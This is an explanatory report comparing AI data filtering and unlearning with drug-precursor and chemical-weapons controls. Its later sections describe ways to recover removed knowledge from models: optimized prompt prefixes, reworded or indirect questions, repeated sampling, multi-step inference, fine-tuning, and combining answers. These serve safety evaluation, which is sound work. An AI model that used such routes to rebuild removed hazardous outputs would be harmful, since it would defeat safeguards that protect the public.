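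*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* gives a theoretical reason why removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that the model will resist learning it later. Complete filtering makes the parameters independent of the excluded data, but it doesn't determine how the model will respond to later training. Two models can start with equally little information about a subject, and one can still learn it much faster.

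In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to produce the slow learner. They filtered medical documents out of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. Gradient ascent has usually worked poorly on finished models, but here ordinary training continued throughout and could repair damage to the model's performance on other subjects.

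They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns show how much worse each model did than the unfiltered model at answering test questions. A developer wants a high number for medicine and low numbers elsewhere.

| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Medical tokens needed (millions) |
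|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 |
| DETER | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 |

DETER needed about 20 times as much medical text as document filtering alone, an advantage that grew with model size from 3 times in the smallest model. It also did less damage to biology than token filtering or RMU. The amounts of text are still tiny, since even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the model's original training data.

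These token counts are so small that they raise a question about the measure. Document filtering alone lasted for 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, which is too little text to learn medicine from. The model probably picked up the papers' style and vocabulary quickly, which lowered its average prediction error, and had already learned much of the rest from biology or from documents the filter missed. The scores on medical questions are more informative, and on those the DETER model stayed behind the document-filtered one to the end of the largest test.

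DETER counts as suppression by the standard of the retrained model, because it pushes the model below the level that filtering alone would produce. A developer may want this. But the experiments test only relearning, and it would be useful to know whether a model trained this way is also worse at combining the biology it kept.

### Keeping two ingredients apart

Industry has promised to control an ingredient in one case, which concerns images. In April 2024, the child-protection organization Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human announced Safety by Design principles against the sexual abuse of children with generative AI. The signatories include OpenAI, Google and Meta. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to removing abuse material from its training data and to separating depictions of children from adult sexual content in the datasets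 for its image, video and audio models.

The pledge's stated reason is compositional generalization, since a model that has learned both may combine them without having seen any abuse material. The pledge is unusual among AI safety measures because it restricts harmless pictures based on what a model could make by combining them with something else.

A year and a half later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that leading companies had cleared several datasets of abuse material. It also warned that this is not enough, that combination remains a real risk, and that more companies need measures against it. The report relies partly on the companies' own accounts, which Thorn did not verify.

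Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of filtering works in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They removed images of children from the training data, because "child" is a clearer category than sexual content. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for the unwanted combination. They trained image generators on two public datasets, with and without the filter, and had people judge the generated pictures.

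The filter was the first weakness. Of more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in captioned pictures, the best found 93.9 percent of the pictures with children. In a dataset of billions of pictures, missing 6 percent would leave millions of pictures of children. The same method also wrongly flagged 35 percent of the pictures without children, so a developer who used it would discard many harmless pictures.

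The models learned enough from the pictures that remained. A filtered model needed only a few more tries than an unfiltered one to produce the harmless combination, although the people it drew looked markedly older. Further training on pictures of children removed most of the remaining protection. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, and none to open-weight models.

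This result shows how little of an ingredient is enough, but it isn't a clean test of reassembly, because the ingredient was never completely removed. To test perfect filtering, the researchers used a cartoon character that first appeared after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model could not draw the character from its name or from 20 written descriptions. After further training on pictures of the character, the model could draw it and combine it with other things. Perfect filtering therefore prevented this image until somebody supplied the missing material, which is another case of relearning.

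Filtering also weakened some of the models' ordinary abilities. On one dataset, a filtered model had more trouble drawing a playground, probably because most of the dataset's playground pictures had children in them. Requests for a mother produced older women, and on the same dataset requests for a woman or a mother more often gave something like a painting than a photograph. A filter that removed fewer images by mistake fixed some of these problems and caused new ones on the other dataset. The usual measure of picture quality showed no significant change in most cases, so a developer who relied on it would have missed these problems.

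A more drastic filter can work better. Creţu and colleagues mention an earlier image generator whose developers removed all pictures of people from its training data and then could not get it to draw people. Few companies would want to offer a model with that limitation.

### Why facts and pictures may differ

Leaving material out of training seems to have worked quite well for specialist biology and badly for images of children. Some of this difference arises because specialist biology is easier to find in the data. Technical writing uses rare words and is concentrated in a small part of the data, whereas children appear in family photographs, advertisements, paintings and the backgrounds of street scenes. Better detectors would reduce the difference.

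O'Brien and colleagues suspect a deeper reason is that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies, which need no precise knowledge. Filtering out toxic language, unlike filtering out scientific knowledge, has given disappointing results, and models trained with less toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A child wearing glasses is closer to a tendency than to a fact, because there are countless acceptable versions and an approximate one will do, whereas an approximate answer to a technical question is often wrong.

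The user also helps with the reassembly when requesting a picture, but not when asking for a fact. A request for a picture of a panda on a bicycle names everything the model needs to include, whereas a factual question leaves out the missing fact.

If that is right, a model's ability to rebuild a removed output depends on how much specific detail it is missing, rather than on whether the output is text or an image. The new cartoon character's design is arbitrary, and neither the permitted pictures nor a written description supplied enough of it. A persuasive article full of false claims takes only ordinary writing skill, because the user can state what it should argue. Viral proteins fall in between, since general rules gave the filtered models about a third of the improvement and the rest depended on specific details.

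The tests exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Researchers asked small language models for exact answers, in one step, about details that are hard to deduce, while they allowed image generators many attempts at pictures that only had to look right. A fairer comparison would give a language model a problem with several acceptable solutions, room to reason and more than one try, which is also closer to how people use these models.

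## How chemical precursor controls handle dual-use ingredients

Governments have long had to deal with harmful products made from everyday ingredients, including illegal drugs and chemical weapons. A precursor is a chemical that can be used to make a controlled drug or a weapon agent. Many precursors also go into medicines, paints and cosmetics, and the European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* adds fertilisers, food additives, plastics and dyes. The International Narcotics Control Board, the UN body that monitors the drug treaties, counted nearly 28,000 international shipments of controlled drug precursors in 2024, totalling 32,000 metric tons plus 5 billion litres, in its *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025).

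Regulators can't ban dual-use precursors without closing the industries that need them, so they allow the trade and try to prevent diversion, the transfer of a chemical from legal to illegal use. But even a control that works perfectly for one precursor may not prevent production of the drug, because traffickers can often switch to another precursor, and may switch again if regulators control the replacement.

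The UN's 1988 drug convention starts from lists of chemicals to control, while the Chemical Weapons Convention starts from the purpose for which someone holds a chemical.

### The 1988 drug convention

The EU and 191 states have joined the United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances. Its Article 12 controls the chemicals listed in two tables. Table I contains mostly chemicals that are close to a finished drug, and Table II mostly solvents, acids and other common industrial chemicals.

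A government or the Board can propose adding a chemical to the tables. The Board then assesses whether traffickers use it frequently and whether the resulting drugs do enough harm to justify international action. It must also consider how important the chemical's legal uses are and how easily legal users and traffickers could each switch to alternatives, so the drafters clearly foresaw substitution. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body made up of governments, takes the final vote. A listing takes effect 180 days after the UN Secretary-General notifies all member states.

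The tables have grown quickly. The International Narcotics Control Board's *Precursors and Chemicals Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture of Narcotic Drugs* (2023) lists 33 chemicals, ten of them added in the previous eight years. The Board's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025) lists 51.

Listing a chemical doesn't prohibit it. Each government has to monitor the chemical's manufacture and sale at home, watch international trade for suspicious orders, and make sure shipments carry accurate labels and documents. It must also be able to seize the chemical when there is enough evidence that someone intends to use it to make illegal drugs.

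Governments must also report each year what they seized, including chemicals outside the tables, and how traffickers obtained it. But only 81 of the 191 states sent their 2023 data by the deadline, and 26 had sent nothing for at least ten years. Just 33 governments explained how diversion or illegal manufacture had taken place, although the International Narcotics Control Board relies on this information to notice new methods.

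### Notice before export

An importing country can require other countries to give notice before they export listed chemicals to it, and 122 governments had made this request by November 2024. Since 2006, the notices have gone through PEN Online, which the Board runs. The exporting authority enters the companies involved, the chemical and the quantity. The importing authority checks that the buyer is genuine and the quantity plausible, normally within 7 to 15 working days, and can object before the shipment leaves. For some stimulant precursors, the exporting authority can also compare the order with the importing country's estimate of its annual needs.

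According to UN News (2026), governments monitored more than 34,000 planned shipments in this way during 2025. In the year to November 2024, importing authorities objected to 8 percent of a similar number of planned shipments. Most objections concerned paperwork, and authorities later released most of those shipments, so the percentage is a poor measure of how many diversions the system prevented.

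Individual cases are better evidence. The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) describes how authorities used PEN Online in March 2025 to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor, enough to make an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of the drug. The chemical had been in Table I for only about three months. Before that, no treaty required exporting countries' governments to give notice of shipments.

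In another case, French authorities gave notice of one ton of two stimulant precursors bound for Libya. The International Narcotics Control Board found the shipment suspicious and, after meetings with the countries concerned, came to believe that someone had diverted it inside the EU. A notice states where a shipment is supposed to go, but somebody still has to check that it arrives. The estimates of yearly needs can also be misleading, since some are more than ten years old and others far exceed actual imports.

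### The surveillance list

The International Narcotics Control Board keeps a limited international special surveillance list of chemicals outside the tables, which it created under a 1996 resolution of the UN's Economic and Social Council. A chemical qualifies if there is substantial information that traffickers use it. Extended definitions cover common derivatives of the listed chemicals, so the list can include a chemical without naming it. A symbol marks chemicals with no recognized legitimate use. According to the Board's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted*, only governments can see the list, presumably because a public list of substitutes would also help traffickers.

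The surveillance list creates no treaty obligations. Governments can voluntarily give notice of exports through a second system, PEN Online Light, which opened in October 2022. In its first two years, 15 exporting governments sent almost 1,700 notices, and importing governments objected to about 13 percent of them. Just over 700 shipments in 2024 came to more than 136,000 tons, four times the weight of listed chemicals recorded in the main system, excluding those recorded there in litres. Governments would find it hard to apply the full controls to a trade of this size.

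Most chemicals in the incidents that authorities report to one another are now outside the tables. In the year to November 2024, the International Narcotics Control Board received reports of more than 500 incidents involving 147 chemicals, of which only 18 were in the tables. Another 38 were on the surveillance list, and 76 were in neither group. The figures show that traffickers have many options, but they don't account for quantity, so a chemical seized once in a small parcel counts as much as one seized by the ton.

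Much therefore depends on companies noticing and reporting suspicious orders for chemicals that the law doesn't control. More than 100 global companies in 19 sectors share information with governments through one of the Board's programmes. But a survey of national authorities that accompanied the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), a study of possible reforms to EU precursor law, found obstacles to reporting. Of the 25 authorities that answered the question, 14 said companies often couldn't recognize a suspicious order, and 14 said companies were reluctant to report one because of the trouble involved.

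### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. Under its general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical, and every precursor of one, is a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

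The condition about type and quantity means that a factory can't escape the rule just by declaring peaceful intentions, since a stock far larger than it could use would count against it. The prohibition also doesn't depend on a list. Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone keeps it to poison people, whether it is an ordinary industrial chemical or a compound invented after governments negotiated the treaty.

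The definition of a precursor is just as broad, covering any reactant that takes part in producing a toxic chemical, at any stage and by any method. It expressly includes the key component of a binary or multicomponent system, a weapon that makes its toxic agent from separate ingredients. The key component is the precursor that most affects the final product's toxicity and reacts rapidly with the other ingredients. Without this clause, a state might have stored the ingredients separately and argued that it had no chemical weapon.

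The convention's lists, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and what inspectors can visit. They don't limit what the convention prohibits.

| Schedule | Chemicals | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapon agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use | At most one ton per country, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes; normally 30 days' notice before a transfer |
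| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large quantities | Declaration above a threshold of between 1 kilogram and 1 ton; no trade with countries outside the convention |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Declaration of plants that make more than 30 tons a year; countries outside the convention must certify the end use |

Several entries in the schedules cover a whole family of chemicals with a similar structure. Governments also have to declare some plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals, because these plants might be able to switch to making more dangerous ones.

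In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that was not in any schedule but was already illegal as a weapon under the general purpose criterion. The following year, member states added it and related chemicals to Schedule 1, which brought them under the rules on declaration and inspection.

Drug law has a weaker rule of this kind. Under the EU's "catch-all clause", member states must block the import or export of an unlisted chemical if there is "sufficient evidence" that someone intends it for illegal drugs. They may also adopt powers such as entering business premises to look for evidence. In the European Commission's survey, 16 of 23 authorities said weak use of this clause was a relevant problem. One called the standard of evidence "too vague and subject to interpretation", and another said it was hard to prosecute offences involving chemicals that often have no official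 identification number.

A rule based on purpose covers new chemicals automatically, but it requires officials to establish what the buyer intends, which is much harder for a customs officer than checking a name against a list. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly avoids this difficulty because the quantity a state stockpiles is often good evidence of its purpose. Quantity is weaker evidence when a small company orders a few drums of a common solvent.

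### From single chemicals to families

For most of the convention's history, drug regulators responded to a substitute chemical by adding it to the tables. This requires evidence that traffickers already use the chemical, so regulators always act after traffickers do. The approach works reasonably well when there are few alternatives, but badly against designer precursors, which are close chemical relatives of controlled precursors, made to fall outside the tables. Producers can make a series of them, each legally a different chemical.

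In March 2022, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs adopted resolution 65/3, which encourages governments that list a chemical to consider controlling closely related chemicals too. That August, Canada issued a temporary order covering the derivatives and analogues of one fentanyl precursor. The United States, Argentina, Mexico and China have also introduced controls on families of related chemicals.

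The Commission on Narcotic Drugs (CND) followed in March 2024 by adding 16 designer precursors from two families to Table I, along with two fentanyl precursors. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) notes that authorities had never detected most of the 16. Those therefore didn't meet the convention's requirement for evidence of illegal use, but every CND member voted to list them.

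This was a real change because regulators acted before the traffickers did. But the UN listed only 16 named chemicals from the two families, so a producer could stay outside its tables by inventing another relative. China's rules cover all relatives of that type, including any that nobody has made yet.

Open-ended definitions can also be hard to apply. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, argues that companies could not reliably tell which of their products fell under a definition based on chemical structure. It says they would have to constantly analyse everything they handle, and that customs officers might also struggle to decide whether a product was covered. This is a serious objection to defining a very broad family of chemicals, especially one that includes chemicals with ordinary uses. It applies less to a list of named related chemicals with identification numbers,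 and the Board has drawn up such a list for governments to use when they work with industry.

EU authorities are cautious about extending controls to related chemicals. Of the 27 that answered a question about this, only 6 wanted to extend controls as widely as possible, while 13 wanted a limited extension or none.

### Precursors with no legitimate use

Designer precursors are easier to regulate than common solvents because honest companies don't need them. A trafficker who orders a common solvent can hide among thousands of genuine customers, but someone who orders several tons of a designer precursor has no plausible explanation. Regulators can therefore ban designer precursors with little harm to industry, so long as researchers can still get small amounts.

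EU law currently makes little distinction between designer precursors and chemicals that drug companies need. It divides listed chemicals into four categories, and Category 1, which has the strictest rules, contains both kinds. The same licensing system applies to both, even though there is no legitimate trade in designer precursors to license. Since January 2022, a Dutch law has let ministers list chemicals with no known legal use.

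In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the EU's two existing ones. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2025) compares three options. Option 1 would make small technical changes, such as better guidance and faster listing. Option 2, which the Commission prefers, would ban a moderate range of designer precursors. Users could apply for exemptions by giving authorities advance notice, and would need a licence for larger quantities. Option 3 would cover a wider range and impose more controls, at a cost the Commission considered too high for the benefit.

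In the survey of businesses, 35 of 70 agreed with a ban of this kind and 6 disagreed. More authorities supported an exemption for small quantities (21 of 27) than a binding list of banned designer precursors (14 of 26). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still described the plan as a proposal in June 2026.

A ban on designer precursors solves only part of the problem, because some of the starting materials used to make them are ordinary chemicals with large markets. If the ban succeeds, traffickers may buy those chemicals and carry out more of the production themselves.

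### How long a listing takes

The EU has continued to list chemicals one by one under its existing rules. The European Union Drugs Agency's *EU controls nine drug precursors following first EUDA assessments* (2026) describes the latest group, which includes eight precursors of synthetic cathinones (a family of stimulants) and one of amphetamine. In 2025, the agency assessed how traffickers obtain and use these chemicals and how controls might affect industry and research. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/314* (2026) is dated 9 February 2026, but companies did not have to comply until 18 September.

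Great Britain took much longer to apply UN decisions. The Home Office's *Circular 003/2026* (2026) explains regulations that came into force on 29 June 2026 and added several groups of precursors to Category 1 of the British list, which inherited the EU's system. The table compares the dates.

| Chemicals | Decision | UN or EU control began | Added in Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fentanyl precursors | UN, 16 March 2022 | 23 November 2022 | 29 June 2026 |
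| Two fentanyl precursors and 16 designer precursors | UN, 19 March 2024 | 3 December 2024 | 29 June 2026 (16 of the 18) |
| Nine stimulant precursors | EU, 9 February 2026 | 18 September 2026 | – |

A UN listing takes more than eight months from vote to effect, plus the time needed to collect evidence and propose it. Great Britain then took another three years and seven months to control the three fentanyl precursors, which Northern Ireland already controlled because EU rules apply there. Other governments can act before the UN deadline. The EU listed most of the 16 designer precursors in June 2024, six months early.

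British criminal law also had a gap. It is an offence to make or supply a precursor while knowing or suspecting that someone will use it to make illegal drugs, but only if the precursor appears in a schedule to the relevant act. Until 1 July 2026, that schedule left out several designer precursors, including one that the UN had listed in 2014, so this offence didn't cover people who made or supplied them, even if they knew about the intended use.

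Most people who deal with the system consider it too slow. In the European Commission's public consultation, 42 of 52 respondents, including all 14 public authorities, said slow listing of designer precursors was a major or moderate problem. In a separate survey of authorities, 20 of 27 said the current way of listing chemicals was unsuited to designer precursors. One interviewee said that "criminals remain various years ahead of authorities" in research on new designer precursors.

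### What legitimate users pay

Listing a chemical creates work for every company that handles it. Under the British rules for Category 1, a business must appoint a responsible officer and obtain a licence even to possess the chemical. It needs a declaration from the end user about the intended use, and an authorization to import or export. It must label and document consignments, report suspicious orders to the National Crime Agency and send the Home Office an annual return. Breaking these rules can lead to up to two years in prison.

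The rules are lighter for less critical chemicals. In Category 2A, a registration replaces the licence and importers don't need an authorization. For one chemical that the 2026 regulations added to this category, several duties apply only to users who handle more than 0.1 kilograms a year. Such thresholds spare laboratories and small firms these duties while authorities still monitor larger buyers.

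Mixtures are harder to regulate. British and EU rules exempt a product that contains a listed chemical if nobody could easily use or extract the chemical. Authorities and companies can disagree about what counts as easy, and EU countries interpret the test differently. Of 67 companies that answered, 30 called the test's subjectivity a major or moderate problem.

The European Commission estimates that its preferred option would save companies about €25 million a year, mostly by replacing paper checks on customers with digital ones and abolishing some authorizations and reports, so existing paperwork must cost at least that much. It estimates that the ban on designer precursors would cost companies a one-off €7.7 million to check their products, if the list had 150 chemicals. Authorities would need a new computer system costing €17 million to €26.6 million, and would spend about 30 percent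 more on enforcement to apply the rules fully online.

These amounts are small for an industry of this size, and most of the savings come from easier procedures rather than weaker controls. The ban costs little because hardly anyone uses these chemicals legally. Banning a chemical that thousands of companies buy would cost much more.

Precursor controls can also burden patients, since many countries restrict the sale of cold medicines that contain stimulant precursors. In 2024, New Zealand relaxed its rules so that people could buy these medicines from a pharmacist without a prescription, but the pharmacist must record the buyer's name and address. The country left its border controls unchanged.

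### Whether controls only displace production

There is good evidence that traffickers switch to other chemicals when regulators list one. Regulators added one stimulant precursor to Table I in 2020, and authorities seized about a third as much of it in 2021 as in 2020. The International Narcotics Control Board describes this as part of a trend in which seizures of a chemical fall after it is listed and unlisted alternatives replace it. Seizures are an imperfect measure of trafficking because they also depend on how hard authorities look. But listing a chemical makes it easier to seize, so seizures should rise if trafficking continues as before. A fall therefore probably means that traffickers used much less of the chemical.

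Critics can argue that precursor controls achieve nothing if the drugs still get made. Before the UN listed the 16 designer precursors, annual seizures from the two chemical families they belong to had reached almost 56 tons and almost 45 tons. Traffickers can also return to older precursors. In 2023, authorities seized more than 15 tons of two long-controlled stimulant precursors, more than in the previous two years combined. Some groups make controlled precursors from unlisted chemicals.

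Production can also move to another country. Methods first seen in Mexico have appeared in South Asia and southern Africa, although the International Narcotics Control Board does not attribute this to controls. Within the EU, 15 of 27 authorities surveyed agreed that uneven enforcement lets criminals operate where they face the least resistance. Seven authorities said illegal trade in precursors inside the EU had grown over five years, five said domestic drug production had grown, and only one reported a decrease. The survey received just 29 replies, so these figures reflect official opinion more than they measure trafficking.

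Defenders of the conventions point to their success in preventing diversion from licensed factories. The UN Information Service says in a press release that diversion of legally produced controlled drugs is now very low, and that diversion of psychotropic substances such as sedatives has virtually stopped. This is an impressive achievement, but it concerns finished drugs, not precursors. The same press release reports record seizures of methamphetamine in East and Southeast Asia. Governments have largely stopped the diversion of some legally produced drugs without preventing illegal laboratories from making others.

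A better argument for precursor controls is that displacement makes production harder for traffickers. They have to find another chemical and a supplier, and often add a stage of production. This may not stop an experienced group for long, since the Board defines a "masked" precursor as one that producers can easily convert back into the controlled chemical. But switching from a common chemical to a purpose-made one also takes traffickers out of legal trade, where they were hard to distinguish from other customers. Companies' opinions are consistent with this. Of the 81 that replied to the survey, 55 considered EU rules moderately or highly effective at stopping diversion of the chemicals that industry uses, compared with 38 for designer precursors.

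The delay has rarely been measured. Based on what happened after similar measures, the European Commission expects its preferred option to substantially reduce trafficking in designer precursors and other unlisted chemicals for two years. It also estimated that the availability of precursors for illegal production would fall by 60 percent. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, asked for a detailed explanation of that figure and said it was unclear how far the measures would reduce crime and harm to health. In response, the Commission explained its method more fully and made the estimate's limitations more prominent.

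If two years is roughly right, the value of a listing depends heavily on how soon regulators act after a new precursor appears. Suppose traffickers use each new precursor freely until regulators list it, and then need two years to recover. If listing takes one year, the controls disrupt trafficking two thirds of the time. If listing takes four years, they disrupt it only a third of the time, and legitimate users still have the same paperwork.

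## How to test whether a removed output can be rebuilt

An AI developer can test before release whether a model can still reach a removed output by another route. Drug regulators, by contrast, usually find out about a substitute precursor after traffickers have started using it. If the output appears, that is fairly clear evidence that the model can rebuild it, but if it doesn't, the model may have lost only the route that was tested.

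The simplest test is to ask the model for the removed output directly. More demanding tests involve rewording the question, asking about particular cases, requiring the model to infer something, or judging several answers together.

### Direct questions

A direct question names the subject and asks for the removed fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. A wrong answer shows that the question no longer works in that format, but it might still work in another. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning with biology questions in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They put computer-optimized text before each question to bring back removed knowledge. Accuracy was 53.9 percent when the model chose a letter from A to D, but 26.3 percent when it wrote the answer out. They recommend reporting results for every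 format, because a developer who used only one could reach the wrong conclusion.

The result also depends on how many answers are sampled. Most tests use a single answer, produced by choosing the most likely token at each step, while chatbots normally choose tokens partly at random. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) sampled 200 answers to each question about invented authors and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers reveals the removed fact. After NPO, the chance was 21 percent with one answer and 75 percent with 128. This measure makes little sense for multiple-choice questions, because ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94 percent of the time.

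### Other wordings and subtypes

Peleg and colleagues tested 25 facts about the Challenger disaster using direct questions, reverse questions ("Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"), and indirect questions that replace the name with "the disaster of January 1986". Each question had 15 wordings, and a fact counted as forgotten only if none of them revealed it. The table gives the percentage of facts that a small Llama model still revealed.

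| Method | Direct | Direct and indirect | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 96 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 |

RMU appears to succeed almost completely on direct questions and fail on the others. The reverse questions are weaker evidence than the indirect ones because only two space shuttles were lost, so a model can guess between them. Peleg and colleagues' JensUn++ trains the model to refuse.

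These models had unlearned from an older dataset. When Peleg and colleagues used their own training data, which includes direct and reverse questions but no indirect ones, NPO's figure for all three kinds of question fell from 96 to 12 percent, while RMU's stayed at 100. A model can therefore fail at this level because its training examples were too narrow, which a developer can fix.

The test also has to check whether the model keeps what unlearning should leave intact. For example, Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger". After unlearning from the older dataset, only the JensUn++ model still gave the right answer, L.

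*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) describes a person by one fact, without giving the name, and asks the model which other fact is true of the same person. After unlearning with NPO, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to direct questions overlapped much less with the correct text, but it still answered 65 percent of the questions without names, down from 100 percent before unlearning. In 92 percent of cases, its written reasoning named the person it was supposed to have forgotten.

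A Llama model did worse on the same test, scoring 35 to 40 percent, but it had also lost at least 48 percent of what it should have kept. Such questions are hard even for models that have unlearned nothing. GPT-5.4 scored 21 percentage points lower on little-known actors when the question left out their names. A low score is therefore informative only when compared with the original model's score on the same questions.

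The equivalent test for images is to ask for particular versions of an erased object. Saha and colleagues found that models with "bird" erased still drew a red bird. Across all the objects they tested, the erased concept still appeared in 23 to 34 percent of pictures, compared with 93 percent before erasure, and it appeared more often when the description was further from the erased name. Passing at this level shows that the developer removed more than a name, but only for the wordings tested.

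### Inference from what remains

The recall and accuracy scores for deep unlearning measure whether a model has lost enough supporting facts. Another approach is to ask the model questions that take more than one step to answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark from August 2026, covers six forms of reasoning.

| Form of reasoning | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Chain | Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and France is in Europe, so he was a citizen of a European country. |
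| Applying a rule | A Quidditch Seeker has to catch the Snitch, and Harry Potter is a Seeker, so Harry has to catch it. |
| Denied consequence | All of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic, and X does not, so X is not his student. |
| Elimination | The minister is Fudge or Scrimgeour, and it isn't Scrimgeour, so it is Fudge. |
| Same entity | Tom Riddle went to Hogwarts, and Voldemort is Tom Riddle, so Voldemort went to Hogwarts. |
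| Shared attribute | Tom can swim and play cricket, and Jack can run and play cricket, so both can play cricket. |

The benchmark has 500 questions of each form about real-world facts and a smaller set about the *Harry Potter* books. A language model wrote the questions, and other models checked that each has a single answer and breaks down into the intended steps.

The score, called forget quality, compares the accuracy of the unlearned model, θ_u, with that of the original model, θ_p, on a set of questions Q:

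FQ = 1 − Acc(θ_u, Q) / Acc(θ_p, Q).

If the original model answers 80 percent of the questions and the unlearned one answers 20 percent, forget quality is 0.75, which the benchmark reports as 75. The score is negative if the model does better after unlearning.

The experiments used three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B) and six methods. Four of the methods are gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and the task vector method. The other two are PALU, which evens out the probabilities of the most likely words at the start of a sensitive answer, and attention shifting, which reduces the model's attention to important words in the forget set. The table gives the results for Llama.

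| Method | Direct | Chain | Rule | Denied consequence | Elimination | Same entity | Shared attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 88.6 | 33.3 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 59.9 | 44.3 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 27.6 | 34.9 | 39.8 | 69.4 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 10.6 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 87.9 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | −26.0 | 14.6 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
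| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | −43.9 | 71.0 | 61.5 | 72.5 |

The task vector method scores 63.5 on chains but only 27.6 on denied consequences, meaning the model kept about 37 percent of its original accuracy on chains and 72 percent on denied consequences. Earlier benchmarks with multi-step questions mostly used chains, so they would have made this method look better than it is. The hardest form varies by method. Gradient ascent does best on denied consequences and worst on elimination, while RMU does well on elimination.

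Some of this variation probably has little to do with memory. In one published example, the question includes the premises that Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and that X won't, so a model that had never encountered *Harry Potter* could answer it. The negative scores also suggest this, because unlearning can't have taught the model the facts it was meant to remove.

The benchmark is also better at detecting residual knowledge than at detecting reassembly. In the chain example, the model has unlearned that Louis Joseph's country was France and has to name the continent. If it answers "Europe", it probably still has the removed fact or has guessed from a French-sounding name. In reassembly, the permitted facts are the steps and the removed fact is the conclusion. The deep unlearning experiments test reassembly more directly.

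A model can also pass because it has become worse at reasoning. PALU halved Llama's score on a general reasoning test. Even before unlearning, the three models answered only 61 to 66 percent of the multi-step questions about real-world facts, compared with 82 to 85 percent of the single-step ones. A pass therefore shows that a particular model failed to make particular inferences, and a more capable model with the same facts might succeed. In the benchmark's separate recovery tests, removed knowledge often came back.

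### Harm spread over several answers

Suppose a publisher doesn't want a model to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. The model might refuse to name the murderer but accurately summarize each chapter, and a careful reader could work out who it is from the summaries. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that judging each answer on its own misses harm spread across several.

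At this level the user combines the permitted answers, so even a model that is bad at inference can fail. A model retrained without the last chapter could also fail, so failure isn't evidence of poor unlearning. The permitted answers may simply contain enough to identify the murderer, in which case the publisher would have to decide whether to give up some of the summaries.

It is hard to show that a removed output cannot be rebuilt, because permitted answers, like visual concepts, can be combined in far more ways than a tester can check. The tester also has to decide who will do the combining, since someone experienced in the subject may need fewer components than a beginner.

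### Tests that teach the answer

To test whether a model can combine components, a tester may have to supply some of them, which can give the model the information the test is supposed to detect. Feng and colleagues argue that existing unlearning tests often do this by accident.

One experiment trained Phi-1.5 on some of the standard questions about invented authors, then tested it on questions about different invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before any of these questions were written, so it had no knowledge of those authors to recover, but its score still rose significantly. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess, much as false documents raised scores in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Deeb and Roger used a model that had never seen the birthdays as a control to detect this effect.

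A prompt can add information too. Feng and colleagues estimated how much a 100-token text could carry if each token came from a vocabulary of 32,000:

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

Specifying the answers to 55 percent of 1,300 questions with four options takes about

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

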